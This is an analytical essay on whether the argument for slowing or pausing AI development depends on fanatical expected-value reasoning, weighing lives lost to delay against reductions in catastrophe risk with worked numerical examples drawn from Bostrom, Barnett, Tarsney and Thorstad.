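# Does the case for slowing AI depend on fanatical expected value reasoning?

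## Slowing AI, the cost of delay, and expected value

Slowing AI means making the most capable AI systems arrive later than they would if their developers worked at full speed. People who favour it mostly fear an AI catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future to AI systems. They hope extra time will lower that risk. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research takes time, and that developers who lack the time to make the next generation of systems safe will fail to do so, even if AI systems do most of the research.

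Slowing AI could also lead to deaths, because advanced AI might speed up medicine enough to save people who would otherwise die of disease or old age during the delay. Critics suspect that advocates of slowing AI can justify these deaths only by multiplying a tiny gain in humanity's chance of survival by an enormous number of future lives. Philosophers call the willingness to reason this way without limit "fanaticism". Whether the case for slowing AI requires fanaticism depends partly on decision theory and partly on how much a delay would improve safety.

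### What slowing AI covers

Proposals to slow AI would last anywhere from two weeks to forever. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would place a lasting US ban on any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also require developers to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, which could take months or years. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

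A cap on risk, by contrast, sets no dates. One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, would give outside assessors the same access to an AI company as its employees. The assessors would estimate the chance that the company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance under a ceiling of, for example, 1 percent a month. A company could carry on if it had good evidence of safety, but would otherwise have to slow down or change its methods. One percent a month is a lot of risk, amounting to about 11 percent over a year, as the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan pairs the ceiling with a deadline, which limits how many months any level of capability may be delayed, because a country that waits too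 long could lose its lead to a rival.

A mild form of slowing is for a developer to hold back a finished model for a while. Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to slow down but considers stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. So a person can favour one form of slowing and oppose another, and an argument for a two-week wait may not support a ban.

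### The cost of delay

An example with round numbers lets us compare the arguments. About 63 million people die each year, and the number is rising. Matthew Barnett, who defends faster AI development, uses an average of 68 million a year for a decade of delay. Suppose that AI would have saved all of these people, but that if nobody slows it down, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 20 percent is an assumption for this example, and other figures would work too.

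| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion |
| Deaths per year that AI would prevent | 68 million |
| Cost of a 10-year delay | 680 million lives (8.3% of people now alive) |
| Cost of a 40-year delay | about 2.7 billion lives (33%) |
| Chance of AI catastrophe without delay | 20% |

The cost figures are based on assumptions that favour the critic of delay, namely that AI capable of ending death from disease and old age would be ready at once without the delay, that its treatments would reach everyone immediately, and that it would also prevent accidents and killings. The 33 percent figure for a 40-year delay also overstates the share of the present generation that would die, because some of the dead would be people born after the delay began. A slowdown that looks worthwhile on these figures would look even better on more realistic ones.

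The length of the delay matters a great deal. If a 14-day wait set medical progress back by as long, about 2.6 million more people would die, roughly a thousandth as many as under a 40-year ban. That is still a terrible loss of life, and people who propose short halts seldom mention it.

### The charge against slowing

Barnett's January 2026 version of the charge is strong partly because he concedes that extinction risk matters and that some slowdowns could be worthwhile. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay for a cut of one point.

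In the running example, cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points saves 820 million of 8.2 billion lives in expectation, while a year's delay loses 68 million. Cutting it by one percentage point saves 82 million, while a decade's delay loses 680 million. Counting only people now alive, the second trade loses about eight lives for every one it saves. To make it look attractive, its defender has to count something else, usually the vast number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Nick Bostrom did this in "Astronomical Waste", the essay Barnett is chiefly answering.

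Barnett objects that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Specialists in housing policy have plenty of data and still disagree about what a rule will do over twenty or thirty years. He argues that a claim to know what delaying AI will do that far ahead is not credible and should not be used to justify massive, concrete harm to people alive today. In his view, assigning an astronomically large value to one side cannot settle the dispute, which should depend on ordinary estimates of how much risk a delay removes and how many deaths it causes.

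He does not use the word "fanaticism", and his complaint about prediction is separate, since a person could reject long-range forecasts and still be willing to risk everything on a tiny probability. But the charge of fanaticism follows naturally from what he says. It combines an empirical claim with a claim about the structure of the argument. The empirical claim is that any realistic slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe too little to make up for the present lives lost to the delay. The structural claim is that, since present lives cannot justify slowing, the case for it must depend on multiplying a small probability by gigantic stakes. The empirical claim is false if a delay would make AI much safer. The structural claim could be false even if the empirical claim is true, because there may be reasons to slow down that rely neither on a count of present lives nor on gigantic stakes.

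### Prospects, expected value and utility

Decision theorists describe an option by its prospect, the set of its possible outcomes and their probabilities. In the running example, going ahead without delay carries an 80 percent chance that AI arrives safely and a 20 percent chance that everyone dies. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If the life of every person now living has equal value and nothing else matters, the 20 percent chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of 1.64 billion lives.

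The problem with maximising expected value appears even in a smaller case. A rescue service can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1-in-500 chance of saving a million, saving nobody if it fails. The gamble saves 2,000 people in expectation, so a rescuer who maximises expected value takes it, even though it fails 499 times in 500.

Most decision theorists require something weaker. They distinguish the value of an outcome, which is how good it is, from its utility, which is how much it counts in a person's decisions. Under orthodox theory, a rational person must maximise the expectation of some utility function, but utility need not be proportional to value. Christian Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) gives the example of someone who maximises the expected square root of the number of lives saved. In the rescue case, saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility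 of about 31.6, while a 1-in-500 chance of saving a million has an expected utility of 1,000/500, or 2, so this rescuer saves the 1,000. Both rescuers agree on the facts and on the fact that saving a million people is a thousand times as good as saving a thousand. They differ only in how they treat risk, and both are rational under orthodox theory.

### Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism

Informally, fanaticism is the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh any sure good if the stakes are large enough. Anti-fanaticism is the view that probabilities below some threshold carry only limited weight, however large the stakes.

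The simplest exact definition of fanaticism compares two lotteries from a summary of Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*. The safe lottery yields value v for certain. The risky lottery yields a larger value V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the claim that for every v and every ε above zero, some V is large enough to make the risky lottery better. Anyone who denies this must hold that for at least one v and one ε above zero, the risky lottery is no better, however large V is.

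Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. A gamble with probability ε of a prize worth V has an expected value of ε × V, which exceeds a sure gain of v when V is greater than v/ε. If v is 1,000 lives and ε is one in a trillion, the gamble has a higher expected value than the sure rescue for any prize above 10^15 lives.

Tarsney frames both views as claims about how a rational person must choose between a good outcome for certain and a gamble that yields either a third, better outcome or a worse one. In his version, losing the gamble can leave the world in a bad state. Narrow Positive Fanaticism is the view that for any good outcome, any worse outcome, and any probability p above zero, some third outcome is so good that a rational person must prefer a gamble with a chance of p or more of getting it. Narrow Positive Anti-Fanaticism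 is the view that for at least some good outcome, some worse outcome, and some p above zero, a rational person must prefer the good outcome for certain to any gamble with a chance of p or less of getting the third outcome, however good that outcome is.

Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism each have a negative version, which concerns losses. A negative fanatic would accept a certain, very bad outcome to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough. Tarsney expects many readers to find this less strange than the positive version. It is also closer to the debate about AI, since delay means accepting a sure loss to avoid a possible disaster. Because fanaticism and anti-fanaticism are both claims about what rationality requires, there are positions between them. Tarsney defends one on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of both views.

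These definitions still do not quite fit AI. If a slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent, the difference is small, but neither probability is tiny. Tarsney calls a choice an extreme tradeoff when one option is certain to make the world better and the other only makes a vastly better outcome slightly more likely and a vastly worse one slightly less likely. A summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* defines General Anti-Fanaticism in terms that fit such choices. It is the view that there is some improvement large enough, and some probability p small enough, that the certain improvement is better than moving p from any outcome, however bad, to any other, however good. In the AI case, the improvement is roughly the lives that medicine would save if nobody delayed AI, and p is the reduction in catastrophe risk.

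The definition doesn't specify a value for p. An anti-fanatic might set the threshold at one in a thousand or at one in a trillion. A percentage point is a hundred million times larger than one in ten billion, so a person can reject fanaticism and still think that a one-point cut in the risk of extinction deserves its full weight.

### What fanaticism is not

People on both sides tend to conflate fanaticism with concern for future people. That concern is a view about whose interests count, so a person can give future generations the same weight as the present one and still refuse to sacrifice anything for a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping them. Fanaticism can also arise when no future people are involved. Tarsney describes an individual choosing among gambles whose prizes are extra years of happy life. If each extra year is worth as much as the one before, and the individual maximises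 expected value, a minuscule chance of enough extra years is worth any finite sacrifice. A critic of delay who counts on AI to lengthen present lives without limit could be fanatical in the same way.

Risk neutrality, which means ranking gambles by their expected value alone, is also different from fanaticism. The square-root rescuer is strongly averse to risk but still a fanatic. If the prize in the gamble rises from a million lives to anything over 250 million, this rescuer abandons the 1,000 people and takes the 1-in-500 chance. However small the chance, a large enough prize has the same effect, and risk aversion only increases how large it must be. Ruling out fanaticism requires a ceiling on utility. Suppose that saving N people has a utility of N/(N + 10,000), which never reaches 1. The sure rescue then has a utility of about 0.09, while a 1-in-500 chance of any prize is worth less than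 0.002, so the rescuer chooses the sure rescue however large the prize is.

Whether the case for slowing AI relies on tiny probabilities also depends on factual beliefs about how dangerous AI is. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at around 40 percent if assessors hold companies to a risk ceiling. The group stresses its uncertainty and offers the numbers only as an illustration. But someone who believed them could argue for slowing down based on a cut of about 35 percentage points, without relying on tiny probabilities. Barnett thinks that the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, because in his reading of history technologies become safer through wide use. If he is right, an advocate of long delays would be betting on a very small shift in probability.

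Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a given delay reduces the risk, and the evidence on this is poor. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. In one scenario in Gan's model, a lab reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent by putting its spare computing power into safety research. But the scenario's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 8 percent figure depends on safety research being at least as productive as the scenario assumes.

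### Five arguments for slowing

Barnett's main target is the argument from an enormous future, but people who want to slow AI have at least four others.

- The enormous-future argument: slowing AI is worth almost any present cost, because even a tiny cut in extinction risk protects an astronomically large future.
- The present-lives argument: slowing AI saves more of the people alive now, in expectation, than it costs.
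- The moderate-future argument: later generations count as well, but only at some limited multiple of the present one, and that is enough to justify a delay.
- The wait-and-test argument: once dangerous systems exist, a short pause is worth taking because testing them then yields a great deal of safety and information.
- The consent argument: a few developers may not impose a serious risk of death on everyone else without their agreement, even if the gamble has a favourable expected value.

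## The argument from an enormous future, premise by premise

Barnett's main target comes from Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*, and was not originally about AI. Bostrom began with the idea that an advanced civilization could support people with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space, so every year before humanity settles other star systems means the loss of an enormous number of potential lives. Although this seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay in settling them would lose only a tiny share of the future that a civilization would lose entirely by destroying itself first. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the idea, later authors typically use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom's title referred to the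 loss from delay.

Applied to AI, the argument has six premises:

1. If humanity survives, the future could hold an astronomical number of lives worth living.
2. Those lives count as much as the lives of people alive today.
3. An AI catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of them.
4. A delay of years or decades would forfeit only a sliver of them.
5. Slowing AI would lower the chance of a catastrophe.
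6. We should choose the option with the highest expected value.

The conclusion is that slowing AI is worth almost any loss to people alive today. Bostrom supplied every part of the argument except the claim about slowing AI, and he addressed the conclusion mainly to utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being.

### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom's 2003 figures cover the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours and has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could sustain 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. The number is much larger if computers can run human minds. Bostrom estimated that a civilization could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. On those figures, a century of delay loses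 about 10^38 potential lives.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* begins with a more modest case, in which humanity never leaves Earth, the planet stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people live on it at any time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Space settlement raises the lower bound to 10^34 years of biological human life, and digital minds raise it to 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives.

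His best-known claim uses only the Earth-bound figure. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, which gives 100 million lives when applied to 10^16. He then gave the digital figure a 1 percent chance of being right, and concluded that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. On his own figures, that cut is actually worth 10^30 lives, ten billion times as many as he stated.

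The claim that delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future comes from similar arithmetic. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so Bostrom judged a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk to be worth more than ten million years of delay. In the running example, a ten-year delay postpones a billion-year future by one part in 100 million. It also loses 680 million present lives, about seven parts in 100 million of the Earth-bound total. A slowdown that cut the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would more than offset both losses.

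### Whether future lives count equally

Many people doubt that we have much reason to bring happy people into existence, even if we have strong reasons to help people who already exist. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then bad because it kills people who are alive, but the millions of generations who would have followed lose nothing, since they never exist.

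Bostrom considered this view in the 2003 paper and reached quite different results. If nobody now alive will live to benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote. He considered this loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override every other goal.

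However, Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance that some present people will live that long below about 1 percent, because technological forecasts have a poor record. Medicine might halt ageing, and people who reached that era might live for billions of subjective years. Even a small chance of such a life could dominate an expected value calculation. But people would have to survive until the technology arrived, which gives them a reason to want it soon. Bostrom therefore concluded that someone who counts all possible future lives should always choose safety over speed, while someone who counts only existing people has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe. He later modelled that choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

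People can give future lives full weight without being utilitarians. Bostrom's reasoning works on any view that adds up the value of separate lives and does not discount the future too steeply. It still works with some discounting, but at a steady rate of 1 percent a year, a billion years of life on Earth with a constant population would count for only as much as 100 years without discounting.

Some reasons to avoid extinction do not depend on counting unborn people. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that we owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These reasons support reducing the risk of extinction, but they don't come with a number like 10^16, so they can't show that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point outweighs 100 million lives.

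### Whether AI successors could fill the future

Barnett accepts that Bostrom's reasoning works for an asteroid, which could leave nobody to settle the universe, but denies that it carries over to AI. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably continue to exist, build their own civilization, and perhaps spread through space. This would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but Barnett thinks the AI systems would replace humanity and the astronomical future would not be lost. If he is right, we have to weigh the deaths AI might cause against the lives it could save, without counting an astronomical number of future lives on either side.

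Bostrom's own definitions support Barnett. In the 2013 paper, "humanity" means intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. Bostrom thinks our descendants might change so much that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*, and that this could be very good. So the end of our species is not automatically an existential catastrophe in his sense. Whether replacement by AI would be one depends on what the replacements are like.

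AI successors might lack consciousness. Bostrom describes a future in which machines create great wealth but nobody exists to benefit from it. AI successors might also be conscious but far less happy than they could have been, or pursue goals that leave out something else of great value. Bostrom classes all of these outcomes as existential catastrophes. Barnett replies that nobody has given a good reason to think that biological brains produce moral value in a way that computers cannot. He also thinks that we have no more reason to expect the goals of AIs to lead to a worse civilization than a human one than to a better one, and he regards the assumption that it would be worse as a bias in favour of our own species.

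The objection depends on that symmetry. Suppose AI successors are equally likely to be worth nothing or exactly as much as our descendants. A takeover would then forfeit half the future's value in expectation, which is still an astronomical loss. Even a 1 percent chance that they would be worth nothing means an expected loss of 10^14 lives from the Earth-bound total, unless there is a matching chance that they would be better than us. Barnett therefore needs AI successors to be at least about as valuable as our descendants in expectation, not just possibly valuable. If their expected value is higher, the argument reverses, because slowing AI would protect the worse of two futures.

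The two expected values are unlikely to be exactly equal. An AI system that killed eight billion people to take control would have shown little concern for the welfare of others, which is some reason to expect less of the civilization it built. But this is weak evidence about what would happen over a billion years, and Barnett could point out that human societies have changed a great deal since their own violent beginnings.

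### Whether later dangers shrink the future

Bostrom's totals describe what humanity could achieve if nothing else destroys it. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that a civilization that survives one danger still has to survive all the later ones.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* sets out a simple model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity's chance of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − r)^2, its chance of surviving the next three is (1 − r)^3, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

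v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20 percent in every century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If it is 0.1 percent, the future is worth nearly a thousand. In either case, removing all of this century's risk while leaving later risks alone adds just one century's worth of value.

Suppose that in the running example the 20 percent risk recurs every century and 10 billion people live in each one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth a twentieth of a century, or 500 million lives, while a ten-year delay would lose 680 million lives. So even somebody who cares equally about every future generation should reject a decade of delay for one point of risk, as Barnett does. A cut of ten points would be worth 5 billion lives and still justify the delay.

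The model also shows why Thorstad finds Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point misleading. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction must average less than about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for this century, around 100,000 times that threshold. Thorstad grants that Bostrom's calculation is correct if it refers to the total risk over the billion years. But people alive today have some control over the risk in their own century and the next few, and very little over the risk a million years from now.

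Assuming that the future gets better strengthens the argument less than one might expect, because the gain from surviving this century still shrinks as the risk in later centuries rises. *High risk, low reward* includes a case in which the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth almost 50,000 present-day centuries if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but fewer than five if it is 20 percent.

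Defenders of the argument usually reply that the danger will not last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations enter a "time of perils" when they invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and become much safer if they learn to control these technologies. *High risk, low reward* adds this to the model by keeping the risk high for a set number of centuries and then lowering it.

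How much this helps depends on how long the perils last. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during the perils and one in a million per century afterwards. If the perils end with this century, cutting today's risk by one percentage point is worth 10,000 centuries of human life. If they last ten centuries, the same cut is worth about 1,300. If they last fifty, it is worth less than a quarter of one century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before it became safe.

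Bostrom gives two reasons to expect a safer future. A disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilization with many self-sustaining colonies, and a technologically mature civilization would have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short time of perils is weak. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that very advanced AI might nearly eliminate the risk of extinction for billions of years.

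That reply changes the argument, as the commenter mhendric pointed out under the post. The argument now requires that AI, if people handle it well, can protect humanity from almost everything else, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that such powerful AI is possible. The reply also affects what kind of slowdown the argument supports. If humanity can become safe only with advanced AI, then the vast future depends on eventually building it, and a temporary delay is much better than a permanent ban.

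### Whether anybody can predict the effects

Barnett uses a comparison with housing policy to challenge the claim that slowing AI would make the far future better. He adds that advocates of delay have to show that it would permanently change the course of the future. If AI systems will end up running the world anyway, a delay only changes when that happens, and its effects become negligible over the very long run.

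Extinction, however, is unusual in having one long-run effect that is easy to predict. If everyone dies in 2040, there will be no humans in the year one million, and we can know this without modeling the time in between. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that over a long enough period, humanity will probably either go extinct or reach technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has developed nearly all the technology it feasibly could. An event that determines which of these happens could therefore matter for billions of years.

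This answers the general complaint about long-range forecasts, but it does not show that a slowdown would save humanity. Whether it would depends on events over the next few years or decades, about which there is a little evidence. The long-term gain from surviving can also largely disappear if dangers keep coming. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, adding one percentage point to the chance of surviving this century adds only about a tenth of a point to the chance of surviving the next ten as well.

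A more thorough sceptic might say that we have no idea whether slowing AI helps or harms the far future. If the possible good and bad effects cancelled exactly, the choice would depend only on present lives. But there is no particular reason for them to do so. With 10^52 lives at stake, a difference in probability of one in 10^40 amounts to a trillion lives in expectation. A person who maximizes expected value would have to act on that difference, even though nobody could hope to measure it or be confident which option it favours.

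### Where fanaticism enters

None of the six premises requires a tiny probability. The relevant probability is the amount by which a slowdown raises the chance of a vast future. This equals the cut in catastrophe risk multiplied by the chance that the future will be vast if humanity survives. If a slowdown cuts the risk by one percentage point, and survival gives an even chance of a vast future, then the slowdown raises the chance of a vast future by one in 200. People routinely take precautions against much smaller risks without being fanatics.

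When critics give reasons to think that the future will be much smaller, defenders often switch to arguing that even a slight chance that the critics are wrong is enough. Bentham's Bulldog supposes that Thorstad's objections make reducing extinction risk a hundred times less valuable, then gives Bostrom's figure of 10^52 people a 0.01 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10^48 expected lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 would create 10^28 of them, so a hundredfold reduction in value makes no practical difference. Bentham's Bulldog answers Thorstad's doubts about population growth in the same way. Birth rates tend to fall as countries develop, so our descendants may not fill the space available to them, but if there is a 1 percent chance that they do, the expected total falls by only another factor of 100.

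Tarsney uses the same reasoning in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, and says explicitly that it relies on fanaticism. He supposes that if humanity survives this century, it has a one in a billion billion chance of a future with 10^52 lives. Surviving is then worth 10^34 lives in expectation, far more than the whole Earth-bound future. This works because the largest estimates dominate an average. Someone who thinks 10^15 and 10^17 future lives are equally likely should expect about 5 × 10^16, five times the middle estimate of 10^16. If the top estimate is large enough, it dominates even when it is extremely unlikely to be right.

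On those odds, a slowdown that cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point raises the chance of the vast future by only one in 10^20. That increase can outweigh 680 million deaths only if we give weight to probabilities that almost any anti-fanatic would ignore. A ceiling on utility would also prevent it from outweighing those deaths. So this reply to Thorstad needs fanaticism, even though the argument it defends may not.

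Tarsney's own estimate is far less extreme. He thinks humanity has at least a 1 percent chance of realizing most of its potential if it survives the next century. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then raise the chance of a vast future by at least one in 10,000. Whether an anti-fanatic should act on that chance depends on the threshold below which chances can be ignored, but acting on it is different from acting on a chance of one in 10^20.

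Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to infinity, arguing that if there is any chance the far future contains infinite value, its expected value is infinite and outweighs everything finite. Another commenter, Arepo, objected that this applies to every option. Some chance of infinite value remains whether or not we slow AI, so both choices have infinite expected value and simple expected value reasoning can't rank them.

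### How the argument can turn against a pause

The stakes are also astronomical if a pause goes wrong. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe comparable to extinction. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could amount to such a regime.

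In the 2026 paper, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several of them would make AI itself more dangerous:

- Research could go underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security could shift the work into military programmes, with less transparency.
- Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends.
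- A pause that comes too early could seem pointless, leaving people less willing to pause when it would help.

Other items on the list threaten the long-term future more directly. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. A brief moratorium might become permanent. A pause would also prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers that advanced AI could have reduced. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to any of this, and he adds that even an unsuccessful campaign could do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research. Anyone who accepts the enormous-future argument has to multiply these dangers by the size of the future, but the 2026 paper does not, because it considers only people who already exist.

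In the running example, AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving safely if nobody slows it down. Suppose a pause would raise this to 81 percent if it ended on schedule, but has some chance, q, of becoming permanent, which would forfeit the vast future just as extinction would. The chance of reaching that future is then 0.81 × (1 − q), which is higher than 80 percent only if q is below about 1.2 percent. If the pause would instead raise the chance of safe AI to 90 percent, it is worthwhile as long as q is below about 11 percent.

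The size of the future plays no part in this calculation, because it multiplies both sides equally. With stakes this large, the case for a pause depends entirely on whether it raises or lowers the overall chance of reaching a good future. This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on a tiny cut in risk. If a pause cuts the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, it does more harm than good unless the chance of its becoming permanent is below about one in 80 million, and nobody could be confident that the chance is that low. A pause that cuts the risk by ten percentage points would still do more good than harm at a much higher chance of becoming permanent.

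But a permanent ban may not be as bad as extinction. On the Earth-bound estimate, it might not reduce the number of future lives, since a billion people could in principle live here for a billion years without advanced AI. On the estimate of 10^52 digital lives, it could prevent almost all of them, so the people who rely on the largest numbers also have the most reason to fear a ban. A permanent ban would be hard to maintain, however. Bostrom himself thinks a halt in technological progress is less likely to hold over longer periods. A ban that collapsed after 300 years would be a catastrophe for people alive now, but it would delay a billion-year future by less than a millionth of its length.

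The danger also varies with the kind of slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day wait has almost no chance of turning into a permanent halt or a world government. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence with no end date, but only in the United States, so the greater danger may be that the work continues in other countries. A worldwide ban would prevent that, but enforcing it would require international control that could itself become permanent.

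## Whether a slowdown is a long shot or a safe bet

Anti-fanatics object to giving up a safe bet, which is sure to do some good, for a long shot that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Developing AI without a ten-year delay is not a safe bet in this sense, because it would save 680 million people only if AI goes well, and nobody knows whether it will. Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026) nevertheless describes the delay in much these terms, as 680 million certain deaths against a small chance of preventing extinction, and calls the benefits of delay "hypothetical".

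### When deaths during a delay count as a loss

Suppose slowing AI by ten years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent. AI might then go well at either speed, go badly at either speed, or go well only if we slow down. In the table, we still assume that AI would end death as soon as it arrived safely.

| How AI turns out | Chance | Deaths if we go fast | Deaths if we slow down |
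|---|---|---|---|
| Well at either speed | 80% | None | 680 million, during the delay |
| Badly at either speed | 19% | 8.2 billion, immediately | 8.2 billion, during the delay or just after it |
| Well only if slowed | 1% | 8.2 billion, immediately | 680 million, during the delay |

Going fast is better only if AI would go well at either speed. If it would go badly at either speed, the people who die of cancer or old age during the delay would otherwise have died sooner in the catastrophe. Slowing down is better in that case, because most people get ten more years, or nearly 80 billion years of life in total.

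So even if 680 million people would certainly die during a delay, going fast might not have saved them. Barnett allows for this when he says that the people who die during a decade of delay "might otherwise have been saved". The loss he describes depends on AI going well, just as the gain from slowing depends on AI going badly without a slowdown.

This correction changes the totals only modestly in the running example. The expected loss falls from 680 million lives to 544 million, because there is a 20 percent chance that going fast would have saved nobody. The expected gain also falls, from 82 million to about 75 million, because some of the people the slowdown protects from catastrophe would die while they waited. A ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point still loses about seven present lives for every one it saves. The correction matters more to people who think AI is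 very dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's illustration, the expected loss is only 170 million.

The table leaves out two possibilities. First, AI might go well only if we go fast, for instance because a pause lets a reckless developer take the lead. The 1 percent in the table is therefore a net figure, and it could be a 3 percent chance that slowing prevents a catastrophe minus a 2 percent chance that it causes one. Second, AI might turn out to be much less powerful than people expect. Barnett points out that nearly every story in which AI wipes out humanity involves extremely capable systems, which could do just as much good. If AI never becomes that capable, there is less at stake either way, because a delay would cause few deaths and prevent few.

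### Comparing the two options

Neither option is a safe bet. Bostrom similarly objects to comparing building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a risky operation.

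Bostrom uses this analogy to argue that refusing to build superintelligence is not safe, but it also shows that building it quickly is not safe. A patient who has the operation today and a patient who waits for a better surgeon both risk dying in surgery. Waiting improves the chance of surviving the operation, but the patient might die before it happens.

Going fast gives an 80 percent chance of a good future that all 8.2 billion people now alive will reach. Slowing down gives an 81 percent chance of one that about 7.5 billion of them will reach, so it makes a good outcome slightly more likely but the benefit slightly smaller.

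This is very different from the standard example of fanaticism, in which someone gives up the certain rescue of 1,000 people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10^15. The fanatic's choice makes it almost certain that nobody will be saved, whereas slowing AI makes the worst outcome less likely. Going fast is more like a long shot than slowing down is, since it accepts worse odds for a bigger prize, but odds of 80 and 81 percent are too close for the label to mean much.

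Adding a vast future does not change this, because humanity could reach that future at either speed, but it can change which option has the higher expected value. The ten-year delay has the higher expected value if survival would also lead to more than about 47 billion future lives. That is less than six times the number of people alive now, so the argument for delay does not rely on astronomical stakes.

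### When slowing is still an extreme tradeoff

However, looking only at the overall odds can make a terrible trade seem reasonable. Suppose a ten-year delay cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 19.9999 percent, a reduction of one in a million. Slowing down would still offer a slightly higher chance of a slightly smaller good, but 544 million lives would be lost in expectation for almost no reduction in risk. Slowing down would have the higher expected value only if the future held more than 540 trillion lives. If the reduction were one in a trillion, the future would have to be a million times larger. Anti-fanatics object to this pattern, in which a bigger future can always make up for a smaller effect on the odds.

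Tarsney's definition of an extreme tradeoff covers these cases. One of his examples is a person choosing between voting and watching television for an hour. Their candidate might have a 50 percent chance of winning, and their vote raises it very slightly, whereas the hour of television makes the world a little better for them whoever wins. Tarsney thinks that people who find it fanatical to sacrifice a lot for a tiny chance of something wonderful will feel the same about sacrificing as much to make a likely outcome very slightly likelier. This seems right. If it is fanatical to let a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of utopia, it is also fanatical to let them die to raise the chance of utopia by one in a trillion when it is already 50 percent.

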